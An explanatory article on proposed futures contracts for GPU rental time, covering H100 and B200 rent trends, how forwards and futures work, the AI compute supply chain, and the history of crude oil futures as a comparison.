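# GPU Computing Power as a Tradable Commodity: The Oil Comparison and the AI Compute Supply Chain

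## Renting AI chips and fixing a price in advance

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), usually Nvidia's, which companies can buy or rent by the hour from a cloud provider. The hourly rent has swung widely since 2023, and exchanges and start-ups now want to let renters and cloud companies fix it in advance with futures contracts. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* compares these to the contracts an airline can use to manage its fuel costs.

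CME Group, an American exchange operator, proposes two such contracts, each on a month's rent of an Nvidia chip (the H100 or the newer B200), and its rival Intercontinental Exchange has announced plans of its own, according to Semafor. CME hoped to start on 5 October 2026 but could not get approval in time from the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. On 29 October the exchanges were still preparing to launch while the CFTC considered more than 100 public responses, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

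### The GPU-hour and the ways of buying it

The unit of sale is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A thousand GPU-hours would keep a standard server of eight GPUs busy for 125 hours, a little over five days.

The hourly rent for an H100 can vary considerably because it depends on what comes with the chip. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, began publishing daily rents for Southeast Asia in September 2026. Each price label in SMM (2026) must include the chip model, its memory, the form of the hardware (such as a whole server), the customer's commitment and the location.

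A customer who rents on demand makes no commitment and pays the cloud company's posted hourly price for as long as the work lasts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers leave these prices alone for long stretches and change them only when too many of their GPUs are idle or when none are. A chart of on-demand prices is therefore flat with sudden jumps, and the share of GPUs in use is a better gauge of week-to-week demand. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than 100 providers and renters every month. It also arranges some rentals itself, so it has inside knowledge of the market and some stake in it.

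Interruptible capacity is usually cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. It suits jobs that can stop and resume. The discount can disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 per GPU-hour for interruptible B200s. Cloud companies call interruptible rental "spot", but in finance the spot price is the price for immediate delivery, interruptible or not.

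With reserved capacity, the customer promises to pay for a set term whether or not it uses the GPUs. Terms run from a month to about three years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* bases its prices on a 25% upfront payment for terms of three months or longer. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, because large buyers turn to it when they cannot meet their demand elsewhere.

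Some buyers, mostly AI laboratories, commit for four or five years. One such deal can cover 50 or 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Renting 24,000 GPUs for five years comes to about a billion GPU-hours.

Most of the money changes hands in the longer contracts, and outsiders rarely learn the prices. Both sides have practical reasons to deal this way. The cloud company can focus its sales effort on a few customers and borrow against their promised payments. The laboratory gets a very large block of capacity at once, along with a say in the storage and networking around the chips. The negotiated price depends on the prepayment, the start date and the design of the cluster, so even a published price would not transfer neatly to another deal. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, suggests a less innocent motive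 as well. Semafor quotes him as saying that companies like Meta and Google "benefit from opaque pricing".

Nobody has measured well how much compute is traded at undisclosed prices. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC says its preliminary understanding is that private two-party agreements account for most of the value, and it asks the public what proportion of transactions takes place at disclosed prices.

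### The rent of an H100 since 2023

The longest public record, from SemiAnalysis, contains two different measures. The composite index averages rental prices across the cloud market, giving the largest clouds more weight than the smaller specialist firms known as neoclouds. The one-year contract range covers the middle half of the deals in SemiAnalysis' survey.

| H100, dollars per GPU-hour (SemiAnalysis) | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
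|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
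| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and July 2025 the composite index fell by 58%, to $2.79. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* attributes the fall to the bursting of a small bubble in demand, and places the bottom after the market shock over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In the contract survey, the midpoint of the one-year range kept falling until October 2025, when it reached $1.70. Most people in the business expected it to fall further, because the Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200, does the same work at a much lower cost.

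Instead the one-year rate climbed almost 40%, to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Demand grew because of freely downloadable models, image and video generation, and above all coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which work in many steps and use compute at each one. Supply tightened as memory chip prices headed for four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the added memory cost, and some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. AI laboratories also renewed their H100 rentals, which kept those chips off the market. The size of the rise is somewhat uncertain, since TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese sources who thought the talk of 40% was exaggerated.

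*The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026), from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that older GPUs would rent for much less without the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that even sellers cannot know whether similar uses will keep appearing. That seems right, so a price rise caused by coding agents gives little guidance about the price in three years.

The dated figures for the rest of 2026 come from other compilers and vary more. In May, Semafor reported that the H100's rental price had risen 63% in a month and that Blackwell rents had doubled since February, citing data from Ornn, a start-up that publishes compute prices. Ornn cannot see the large private contracts and relies on short-term prices at smaller clouds, which tend to be more volatile. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69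 a month earlier, and that its B200 price was $6.75. It attributes the H100's rise to companies falling back on the older chip because they could not get enough of the newer ones.

By mid-October, H100 rental prices differed considerably depending on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, at $2.74 an hour, with the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates, at $3.53. The 79-cent gap is only a rough measure of the difference between asking and paid prices, because the two figures measure different things and cover slightly different days.

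The B200's rental price has moved further. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, more than three times the H100's $2.95. EconoTimes did not say who compiled these "implied" prices or how, and they are not a continuation of Ornn's September figures. Still, four years after its launch, the H100 was renting by the hour at about the same rate as under a one-year contract in early 2023.

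Platts, a more established price publisher owned by S&P Global that covers oil, gas and electricity, has since started assessing GPU rental prices. Its daily assessments began on 1 December 2026 and cover on-demand and interruptible rental of the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*).

### From a private promise to a futures contract

Suppose a laboratory will need 1,000 GPU-hours in six months, and a cloud company will have 1,000 to rent out. The spot price today is $3.00 per GPU-hour. Unless they fix a price in advance, the lab will pay the spot price at that time, which would come to $4,000 if the price rises to $4.00 or $2,000 if it falls to $2.00. The cloud company will earn less if the price falls.

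They could agree today that the lab will pay $3.00 an hour in six months. This is a forward, a private agreement that sets the price now for something one side will supply later. They might well agree on less than $3.00 if they expect chips to become less scarce. Traders call a market backwardated when forward prices are below the spot price, and some think compute is such a market. A reservation that starts at a future date is effectively a forward, and cloud companies sell many of these. SemiAnalysis found that by the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

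The drawback of a forward is that it ties together two particular parties, who have to find each other and settle every detail. Each then depends on the other's honesty and solvency. If the spot price climbs to $5.00, the cloud company could earn $2,000 more by breaking the contract, and if the price collapses, the lab is tempted to break it. A lab that cancels its project still owes the money and must find someone to take over the hours. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

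A futures contract is a forward with everything standardised except the price. The exchange sets the chip, the quantity and the dates, and anyone can buy or sell. Suppose one contract covers 1,000 GPU-hours, and the lab buys one at $3.00 per GPU-hour while the cloud company sells one. Neither needs to know who the other is, because a clearing house becomes the seller to the lab and the buyer to the cloud company. It must meet its obligations to each of them even if the other defaults. Either side can leave early by making the opposite trade.

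The clearing house protects itself by requiring both sides to deposit collateral, called margin, at the start, perhaps $400 each. If the futures price rises to $3.20 the next day, the cloud company loses $200 on its contract. The clearing house moves that $200 from the cloud company's account to the lab's and may require the cloud company to deposit more. Because the losing side pays every day, no large debt can build up. However, the cloud company must find the cash now, although it won't collect the higher rent on its GPUs for six months.

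The contract can end in two ways. With physical delivery, the cloud company gives the lab 1,000 hours on working GPUs and the lab pays for them. With cash settlement, nobody delivers anything, and the loser pays the winner the difference between the agreed price and a published price, called the reference index. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering access to GPUs is difficult.

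Suppose the index ends at $4.00. The lab has gained $1,000 on its contract and rents its 1,000 hours on the open market for $4,000, so it has paid $3,000 overall. The cloud company earns $4,000 from its customers and has lost $1,000, which also leaves $3,000. At $2.00 the payments run the other way and the totals are the same. In general, for *N* hours, an agreed price *F* and a final price *S*, the lab's cost is

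*N* × *S* − *N* × (*S* − *F*) = *N* × *F*,

and the final price drops out. Both parties have hedged: each holds a position that gains when its own business loses. The lab has also given up the saving it would have made had rents fallen.

The final price cancels out only if the lab's actual rent equals the index. If the lab pays *P* an hour, its cost is *N* × *F* + *N* × (*P* − *S*). The lab could budget for a constant gap between *P* and *S*, but the gap may change, and traders call this basis risk. In SemiAnalysis' table, the one-year contract rate rose by 65 cents from October 2025 to March 2026, while the composite index fell by 4 cents. A lab that paid contract rates and held a future tied to that composite would have borne the whole increase and lost a little on its hedge as well.

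Labs and cloud companies will not always want to trade on the same day or in equal amounts, so speculators take the other side of the trade. A speculator neither owns nor needs GPUs, but might sell the lab its contract at $3.05 in the belief that the rent will fall. Semafor expects trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street to take part, and warns that a market with speculators but no commercial users would be gambling. The CFTC considers speculation useful if the market works, because prices would then combine many people's beliefs about future demand for AI.

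A perpetual future has no end date, so regular payments between buyers and sellers, rather than a final settlement, pull its price towards the spot price. If the perpetual trades at $3.10 while the index is at $3.00, buyers pay sellers a small sum every few hours or days, which makes buying less attractive until the prices converge. *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that a policy group linked to Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, has asked the CFTC to allow perpetuals on compute. The CFTC has asked whether they would meet any commercial need that existing products cannot. The lab in the example could buy a perpetual and sell it after six months. This would protect it against a rise in rents, but it would not know until the end how much the regular payments had cost.

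## Chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and software users

When the price of a GPU-hour changes, some companies in the AI compute supply chain gain and others lose. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, sets out a common way of dividing that chain. Its five layers, from the bottom up, are energy, chips, infrastructure (data centres and the systems that make thousands of processors work as one machine), models and applications. Cloud companies in the infrastructure layer rent GPU-hours to companies in the model layer, which train and run models.

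Estimates of the size of this business vary widely. The CFTC cites a calculation by the economist Federico Bandi that the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. In *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, a study for Boston Consulting Group, Belt and Thomas (2026) put the market at $360 billion in 2025 and about $2.3 trillion in 2030. They seem to add together sales of chips, GPU rental and tokens, which would count some of the same compute three times. Their figures imply about $400 billion for chips in 2030. Nvidia's data-centre business alone already sells at that annual rate, so that chip forecast looks low.

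### Where the money for an hour goes

At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 GB300 GPUs to 50 megawatts, each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 2.1 kilowatts. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 17 cents an hour.

The hardware costs far more. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that Nvidia can earn about $25 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of data centre that uses its Blackwell chips. That is $52,000 per GPU, or $1.19 an hour if the GPU runs continuously for five years. At Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75%, roughly 89 cents of that is gross profit, and the other 30 cents goes to the companies that make and assemble the parts.

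The rest of the rent has to cover the building, cooling, staff, interest and the cloud company's profit. In late November the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, which was very profitable for anyone with uncommitted ones to rent out.

### Energy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a GPU-hour, yet Huang calls energy "the binding constraint" on AI, and Futurum's *Five Layers of the AI Cake* (2026) calls it "increasingly the gating factor". The constraint is on quantity, because a data centre cannot run without a grid connection and new connections take years.

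Companies now measure their deals in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that it had secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI to use at a single campus in Ohio.

No power company has a position like Nvidia's in chips. Regional wholesale markets, regulators and long-term contracts set the price of electricity, and GPU rents have little effect on it. Lower rents would hurt a power producer only if they led cloud companies to switch off data centres or cancel new ones.

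### Chips

*AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of high-end AI chips above 80%. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own processors. There is even less choice further up the chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and most of the rival chips, and Xing estimates that it needs about two years to expand. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips require.

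Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of this, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from neoclouds and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of sales in the first half of the financial year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Nvidia did not name them, and a direct customer can be a server maker buying for another company, so the figures don't show which cloud companies end up with the chips.

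Nvidia sets the price of its chips, but its suppliers have some influence over it. Memory became so expensive in 2026 that Nvidia expects its gross margin to dip to 71–72% in the current quarter. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, quoted in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), says Nvidia has been raising its prices by about 15% to recover the cost.

Nvidia has already been paid for the chips in use, so falling rents hurt it later, when cloud companies that expect to earn less per hour order fewer chips or bargain harder. A sharp drop in orders would hurt because Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, more than three times its latest quarterly revenue. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

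### Infrastructure

Hyperscalers and neoclouds both sell GPU-hours, but a fall in rents affects them differently. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Hyperscalers post prices for on-demand use and negotiate large deals privately. They also use many GPU-hours for their own models and products, and they rent extra capacity from neoclouds when their own sites cannot meet demand. Lower rents would reduce both what they earn from customers and what they pay neoclouds, but would not change their accounts for the hours they use themselves.

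Renting out GPUs is nearly the whole business of a neocloud. Nvidia's neocloud partners expected to have 8 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. When rents fall, neoclouds lose money only on capacity that no customer has reserved at a fixed price. Little capacity is exposed in this way at present. Belt and Thomas report a data-centre vacancy rate of 1% and say that customers have committed to roughly 92% of new capacity before it is built. The danger for a neocloud comes later, when its contracts run out and it has to find new customers at the market rent.

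### Models and applications

Model developers buy GPU-hours and sell tokens, and a few of them buy in very large quantities. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, 50% more than all of Nvidia's neocloud partners combined were due to have by the end of 2026.

Lower rents help a developer that rents GPUs by the month, but not one that has signed for five years at a fixed price. The developer with the fixed price may lose ground to a rival whose cheaper GPU hours let it charge less for tokens. Developers sign long contracts anyway because they fear running short of compute. Belt and Thomas explain that a laboratory with too little might be unable to train its next model or serve new users, which would cost it more than paying for idle chips. Some companies hold far more capacity than they use, and the same study cites a finding by the software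 firm Cast.AI that certain business customers use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they rent or own.

Software firms pay model developers by the token. Until recently, many business users paid a flat subscription, so changes in the cost of compute did not affect their bills. When compute ran short, the model developers limited usage or slowed their responses. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving its enterprise customers to $20 per seat plus a charge for every token, and OpenAI started metering Codex the same month. Belt and Thomas expect prices to vary with demand next, as wholesale electricity prices do on hot afternoons.

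Model developers set the price of tokens, but competition limits what they can charge customers who can switch. A company can move a summarising tool from one model to another fairly easily, but switching is harder if it has had a model specially trained on its own data. Either way, software firms benefit from lower GPU rents only if the developers pass on the savings.

The application layer is the most dispersed, and Huang expects it to produce the largest economic benefit, according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. Much of the money for the lower layers also comes from this layer. Nvidia says that nearly 20 AI start-ups now take in more than $1 billion a year, that investors put over $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, and that roughly 70% of such funding goes to compute.

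| Layer | Size or concentration | Who sets the selling price | If GPU rents fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Many regional suppliers | Power markets, regulators, long contracts | Little change unless data centres close |
| Chips | Nvidia has over 80% of high-end AI chips | Nvidia, under pressure from memory costs | Loses later, through weaker orders |
| Infrastructure: hyperscalers | Top five investing nearly $800 billion in 2026 | Posted prices and private deals | Mixed |
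| Infrastructure: neoclouds | About 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026 | The rental market, and talks with large customers | Lose on capacity without a fixed-price contract |
| Models | OpenAI alone has commitments for about 12 gigawatts | Developers, limited by competition | Gain, unless they have locked in a price |
| Applications | Nearly 20 start-ups above $1 billion a year | Software firms | Gain if token prices follow |

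### Why large cloud companies may prefer private prices

Neoclouds would naturally sell futures and model developers would buy them. Hyperscalers fit less easily into this trade. Don Wilson's point about opaque prices also applies to bundling, the sale of GPU time together with other services.

A customer who buys GPUs as part of a bundle may not know what it pays per GPU-hour. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year with one cloud company on GPUs, storage, databases and support, and receives 20% off the total. The bank cannot tell exactly what the GPUs cost, so a neocloud that offers only GPUs has trouble proving that it is cheaper. A published hourly price would give the bank something to bargain with. Belt and Thomas agree that data-centre companies have had little reason to support open benchmarks, but add that some may change their minds if transparency lowers their borrowing costs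 or helps them win customers from secretive competitors.

Hyperscalers that design their own chips also have less need to hedge. When Google trains a model on its own TPU processors, a futures contract on B200 rental prices gives it little protection. But Amazon, which also designs its own AI chips, still depends on outside supply and agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

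Wilson's argument is more convincing about hyperscalers as sellers than as buyers. Semafor groups Meta and Google with the companies hurt by rising rents, and such companies could use the futures to protect themselves. Meta has mostly used its compute for its own products, so it has no bundle to defend. It might still prefer private prices if it gets discounts its competitors don't know about.

The futures market may be able to succeed without the hyperscalers, though Semafor expects it to fail without them. The same article points out that airlines do not hedge their fuel, and the oil futures market works without them. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, the neoclouds' 8 gigawatts would power about 3.8 million GPUs, or more than 30 billion GPU-hours a year. A small fraction of those hours would be enough for a busy market.

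It is less clear that the neoclouds want to trade. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has no busy compute-trading desk, even though its co-founders used to run energy hedge funds. Semafor takes this as a sign that compute trading will be adopted slowly, but CoreWeave may have little to hedge while its long contracts last.

### Whether Nvidia would welcome a futures market

Nvidia sells hardware rather than renting it out by the hour, so it has no ordinary rental income to protect. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman still predicted, in the subtitle of *The coming GPU futures market* (2025), that Nvidia "will hate it".

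A cloud company deciding whether to pay $52,000 for a GPU has to guess what an hour on it will rent for in two or three years, and it currently has no public price to check against. An active futures market would provide one for every month ahead. If prices were lower for later months, buyers would cite them when negotiating the price of GPUs. The decline would probably be steepest just before a new generation of chips, when Nvidia still wants customers to buy the current one. Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in August 2026, and Nvidia says it produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost of the latest Blackwell systems. A buyer who believes even part of that will not pay much for an hour on a B200, a Blackwell chip, in 2028.

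The proposed contracts would make Nvidia's chips the standard for pricing compute. They could also relieve Nvidia of a risk it now carries. Lenders usually want a neocloud to have a long-term customer for an entire data centre before they finance the building. Nvidia has begun to stand in for that customer by promising to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, in return for a share of the revenue above a minimum.

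In a hypothetical deal, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's data centre $100 million a year and receives 20% of anything above that. If the site earns $150 million, Nvidia collects $10 million. If it earns $70 million, Nvidia owes $30 million and gets the use of some unsold GPUs. Nvidia in effect sells the neocloud insurance against low rents, and its share of high rents is the premium. Kress told investors that Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

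Nvidia now gains directly when rents rise, and it could use futures to protect itself against a fall. The sums are still small compared with its hardware sales. Gerut reports that Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $108.5 billion, but nearly all of that supports the Ohio campus, and only $3.5 billion backs the leases of cloud companies. Its indirect exposure is much larger. Nvidia expects AI laboratories that rely on its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business next year, and the investor Tunguz (2026) counts $101 billion of Nvidia equity stakes in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. If traders and banks took on more of the risk of low rents, Nvidia's customers might need less of its help.

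Nvidia's attitude probably depends on how scarce chips are. Friedman wrote in July 2025, after rents had fallen for more than a year, when a public forecast of further falls would have hurt Nvidia's sales. In a shortage, such a forecast does little harm, and Nvidia has more to gain from anything that helps its customers borrow.

### The layers as an oil industry

People who compare compute with oil tend to cast Nvidia as the producer, data centres as the pipelines, model developers as the refiners and software users as the motorists. The comparison fits model developers best. Refiners buy crude and sell petrol, model developers buy GPU-hours and sell tokens, and both live on the difference. Like motorists, software users pay a retail price that only loosely reflects the wholesale price, though a software firm that spends millions on tokens is more like an airline, which buys fuel in large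 volumes.

Nvidia is closer to a maker of drilling rigs than to an oil producer, because it sells the equipment other companies use to produce computing power. The cloud companies are the producers, since they own that equipment and sell its output. Google has its own chips, data centres, models and applications, so it resembles an integrated oil company that owns everything from the well to the petrol station. Such companies also used to price much of their crude privately.

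Compute has no real counterpart to oil pipelines. Pipelines and tankers move oil to wherever prices are high, which is why, as Belt and Thomas note, a barrel in Houston and a barrel in Rotterdam cost within a few dollars of each other. A GPU in Virginia cannot replace one in Frankfurt if the data has to stay in Germany or the answer has to arrive immediately. Unsold oil can be stored, but an idle GPU's hour is lost. A refinery gets about the same amount of petrol from a barrel every year, while model developers keep finding ways to produce more tokens per GPU-hour, so demand for GPU-hours is harder to predict from demand for tokens.

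### Nvidia and OPEC

Xing compares Nvidia's influence on the GPU market with that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that agrees on production targets. Nvidia has the larger market share, since OPEC's members pump well under half of the world's crude. Xing also writes that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, and that speculators hoarded the chips.

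OPEC's members keep the price up by holding back oil they could produce, whereas Nvidia is selling every chip it can get made. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its next financial year and said demand would support more if its suppliers could keep up. It raised that forecast in November, Shilov reports. The memory makers, whose higher prices Nvidia has had to accept, may be closer to OPEC's position.

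Nvidia's new chips also compete with the ones it has already sold. Motorists burn OPEC's oil within months, but an H100 that Nvidia sold in 2023 is still for rent today. Nvidia responds by launching better chips that make the old ones look expensive by comparison, while OPEC cannot improve its oil in this way.

Nvidia does not set the hourly price of GPU time either. The H100's rent rose in early 2026 largely for reasons that had little to do with Nvidia's prices, such as the spread of coding agents. Xing thinks that Nvidia's dominance rules out futures on the chips themselves, because a contract on something that one company prices would mostly be a bet on that company's decisions. He considers futures on GPU time more feasible.

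Nvidia could still move rents by changing a launch date or by choosing which cloud companies receive scarce chips first. It knows its own shipping schedule months before anyone else, and its revenue-sharing deals now give it a direct interest in rents. If it ever traded compute futures, the traders on the other side would have reason to worry.

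## Crude oil: how a commodity market was built

When CME Group (2026) announced its GPU futures in May, its chairman, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century". In an August CME release, Pete Keavey, the company's head of energy products, said that oil had "evolved from spot trading into a global derivatives market" and that futures would make compute a tradable commodity too. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) reports the view of the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, that futures and other organised markets have historically grown up around commodities that are scarce and important to the economy.

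Salmon (2025) argues in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that oil and gas companies struggled to raise money for exploration until crude futures arrived in 1983, and that auctions of radio spectrum had a similar effect on investment in the 1990s. He doubts that investors will put trillions of dollars into data centres unless they can hedge. The oil part of this argument is weak. High oil prices drove American drilling to a peak at the end of 1981, more than a year before crude futures existed. Drilling collapsed with the oil price in 1986, when companies could already hedge.

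### From posted prices to a spot market

Selig's rule does not fit oil very well either. The world depended on crude for most of the twentieth century without a lasting futures market in it. A few large companies, known as the Seven Sisters, controlled the oilfields of the Middle East as well as tankers and refineries, so most crude passed from one branch of a company to another. The companies also published "posted" prices at which they offered to sell. Around 1950 the official Middle Eastern price was $1.75 a barrel, according to the Economic Research Forum's *How the Middle East oil pricing system emerged in the 1940s* (2018). The posted price of Saudi crude then stayed at $1.80 throughout the 1960s, so there was little need to hedge it.

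The producing countries taxed the companies on the posted price, so a lower posted price reduced government revenue. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union undercut the Seven Sisters, who responded by lowering their Middle Eastern prices without telling the governments. Variant's *Compute as a Commodity*, an investment firm's study of when GPU futures might work, traces the founding of OPEC and the later nationalisations to that dispute. In the 1970s governments took over many of the fields, and companies that had lost their own crude had to buy it from others.

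British tax policy unintentionally added sellers to the oil market. When a company both produced and refined North Sea oil, the Treasury claimed the right to decide what that oil was worth for tax purposes. Selling the oil to an unrelated buyer gave the company an actual price to report. Till (2015), in *Case Studies on the Success or Failure of Futures Contracts*, cites the economist Philip Verleger's view that producers therefore sold their own crude and bought other companies' crude to refine, which created the first observable spot market.

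Meanwhile OPEC had taken over from the companies in setting official prices, and it kept that power until the mid-1980s. Spot trading grew at the same time. *The Pricing of Crude Oil*, written by US Senate staff in 2003, states that less than 3% of the world's crude traded on the spot market before 1979, and about a third by 1989. The US government stopped controlling the price of domestic crude in January 1981.

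### The 1983 contract

The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), now part of CME, was best known in the 1970s for potato futures, which nearly ruined it. In 1976 a trader who had sold Maine potato futures was shipping in potatoes from Idaho to deliver, while a trader who had bought the futures tied up most of the railway wagons needed for delivery. Sellers failed to deliver 50 million pounds of potatoes. NYMEX needed something else to trade, and in 1978 it launched futures on heating oil. The big oil companies were hostile at first, and one executive called oil futures "a way for dentists to lose money", according to Till.

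NYMEX followed with crude futures in March 1983, when a barrel cost just under $30. One contract covers 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a light crude with little sulphur that refiners can easily turn into petrol. The seller delivers it at Cushing, a small town in Oklahoma. According to CME Group's *Why Cushing Matters*, the exchange chose the town because it already had pipelines, refineries, storage terminals and a busy trade in physical oil. John Krus, who sat on the committee that designed the contract, told CME Group that the prospect of a visible price won over much of the industry.

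Very few traders of oil futures take delivery. Over the seven years that the December 2001 contract traded, they bought and sold 5 billion barrels and delivered 31,000, or 31 contracts. Delivery still matters because any trader can insist on it. If the futures price is well above the spot price when the contract expires, Wisner and Skadberg explain, firms can profit by selling futures, buying the commodity and delivering it. Their trades bring the two prices together. This stopped working for NYMEX's Maine potato contract. So few potatoes met the contract's terms that the futures price no longer settled near the cash price, hedgers lost confidence, and NYMEX dropped the contract in 1986.

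OPEC's official price broke down in the same year, after demand fell and countries outside OPEC pumped more. Fattouh (2010), in *An Anatomy of the Oil Pricing Regime*, dates the shift of pricing power from OPEC to the market to 1986–88. Exporting countries began linking their prices to the market when the NYMEX contract was only in its fourth year, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Oil Pricing Systems*, and the futures market later became the main place where traders discover the price.

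Some oilmen never liked oil futures trading. Leon Hess, whose company made more than $200 million from futures during the Persian Gulf crisis, told a Senate committee in 1990 that without NYMEX there would be "ample oil and reasonable prices all over the world".

### Pricing 300 kinds of oil from three

Crude oil is much less uniform than the comparison with compute suggests. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Pricing of Crude Oil* (2012) reports more than 300 types, which differ in density and sulphur, and most have no market price of their own. Buyers and sellers price them against one of a few benchmarks, chiefly WTI, Brent from the North Sea and Dubai from the Gulf.

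Suppose a refinery agrees to buy Nigerian crude every month for a year at Brent plus $1.50. If Brent is $70 when a cargo loads, the refinery pays $71.50. It can buy Brent futures to protect itself against a rise in Brent, although no exchange has an actively traded contract for Nigerian crude. The remaining risk is that sellers will ask for Brent plus $4 the following year.

The Reserve Bank estimates that about 90% of physical crude was sold under medium- and long-term contracts in 2012, so private deals have continued. These deals take their prices from the public market.

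Price reporting agencies such as Platts and Argus largely determine the Brent benchmark price. They collect trades that companies volunteer and use judgement when there are few trades. Their prices for Tapis, a Malaysian crude that was once the Asian benchmark, have differed by as much as $5 a barrel. Tapis faded as a benchmark when exports dropped from about eight cargoes a month to one. Brent production also shrank, but Brent survived as a benchmark because the industry accepted crude from three neighbouring North Sea fields as a substitute.

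### Storage arbitrage

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it at the same time where it is expensive. If a good can be stored, traders can also buy it today and, at the same time, sell it for delivery in a later month.

Suppose a barrel costs $70 now and costs 80 cents a month to hold: about 30 cents of interest on the money and 50 cents for the tank and insurance. Three months of that comes to $2.40. If the three-month futures price is $73, a trader can do the following:

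1. Borrow $70, buy a barrel and put it in a tank.
2. Sell a three-month futures contract at $73 on the same day.
3. Wait three months, paying $2.40 in all, then deliver the barrel and collect $73.

The trader keeps 60 cents a barrel, or $600 on a contract of 1,000 barrels. It makes no difference whether oil costs $50 or $100 by then, because the trader fixed both prices on the first day. Other traders will do the same. Their buying raises the spot price and their selling lowers the futures price until the gap is no more than $2.40. If the spot price stays at $70, the three-month price cannot remain above $72.40. In general, with a spot price *S*, a monthly carrying cost *c* and *T* months to go, the futures price *F* obeys

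*F* ≤ *S* + *c* × *T*.

The trade requires credit. If oil jumps to $90, the trader must pay roughly $17 a barrel in margin and recovers it only when the stored barrel sells at the higher price.

The futures price has no equally firm lower limit. If it were $65, someone storing a barrel could sell it now for $70 and agree to buy one back later for $65. But refiners keep oil in their tanks because running out would stop the refinery, so they may refuse to sell. Futures can therefore fall far below the spot price in a shortage, but in a glut they can exceed it by no more than the cost of storage.

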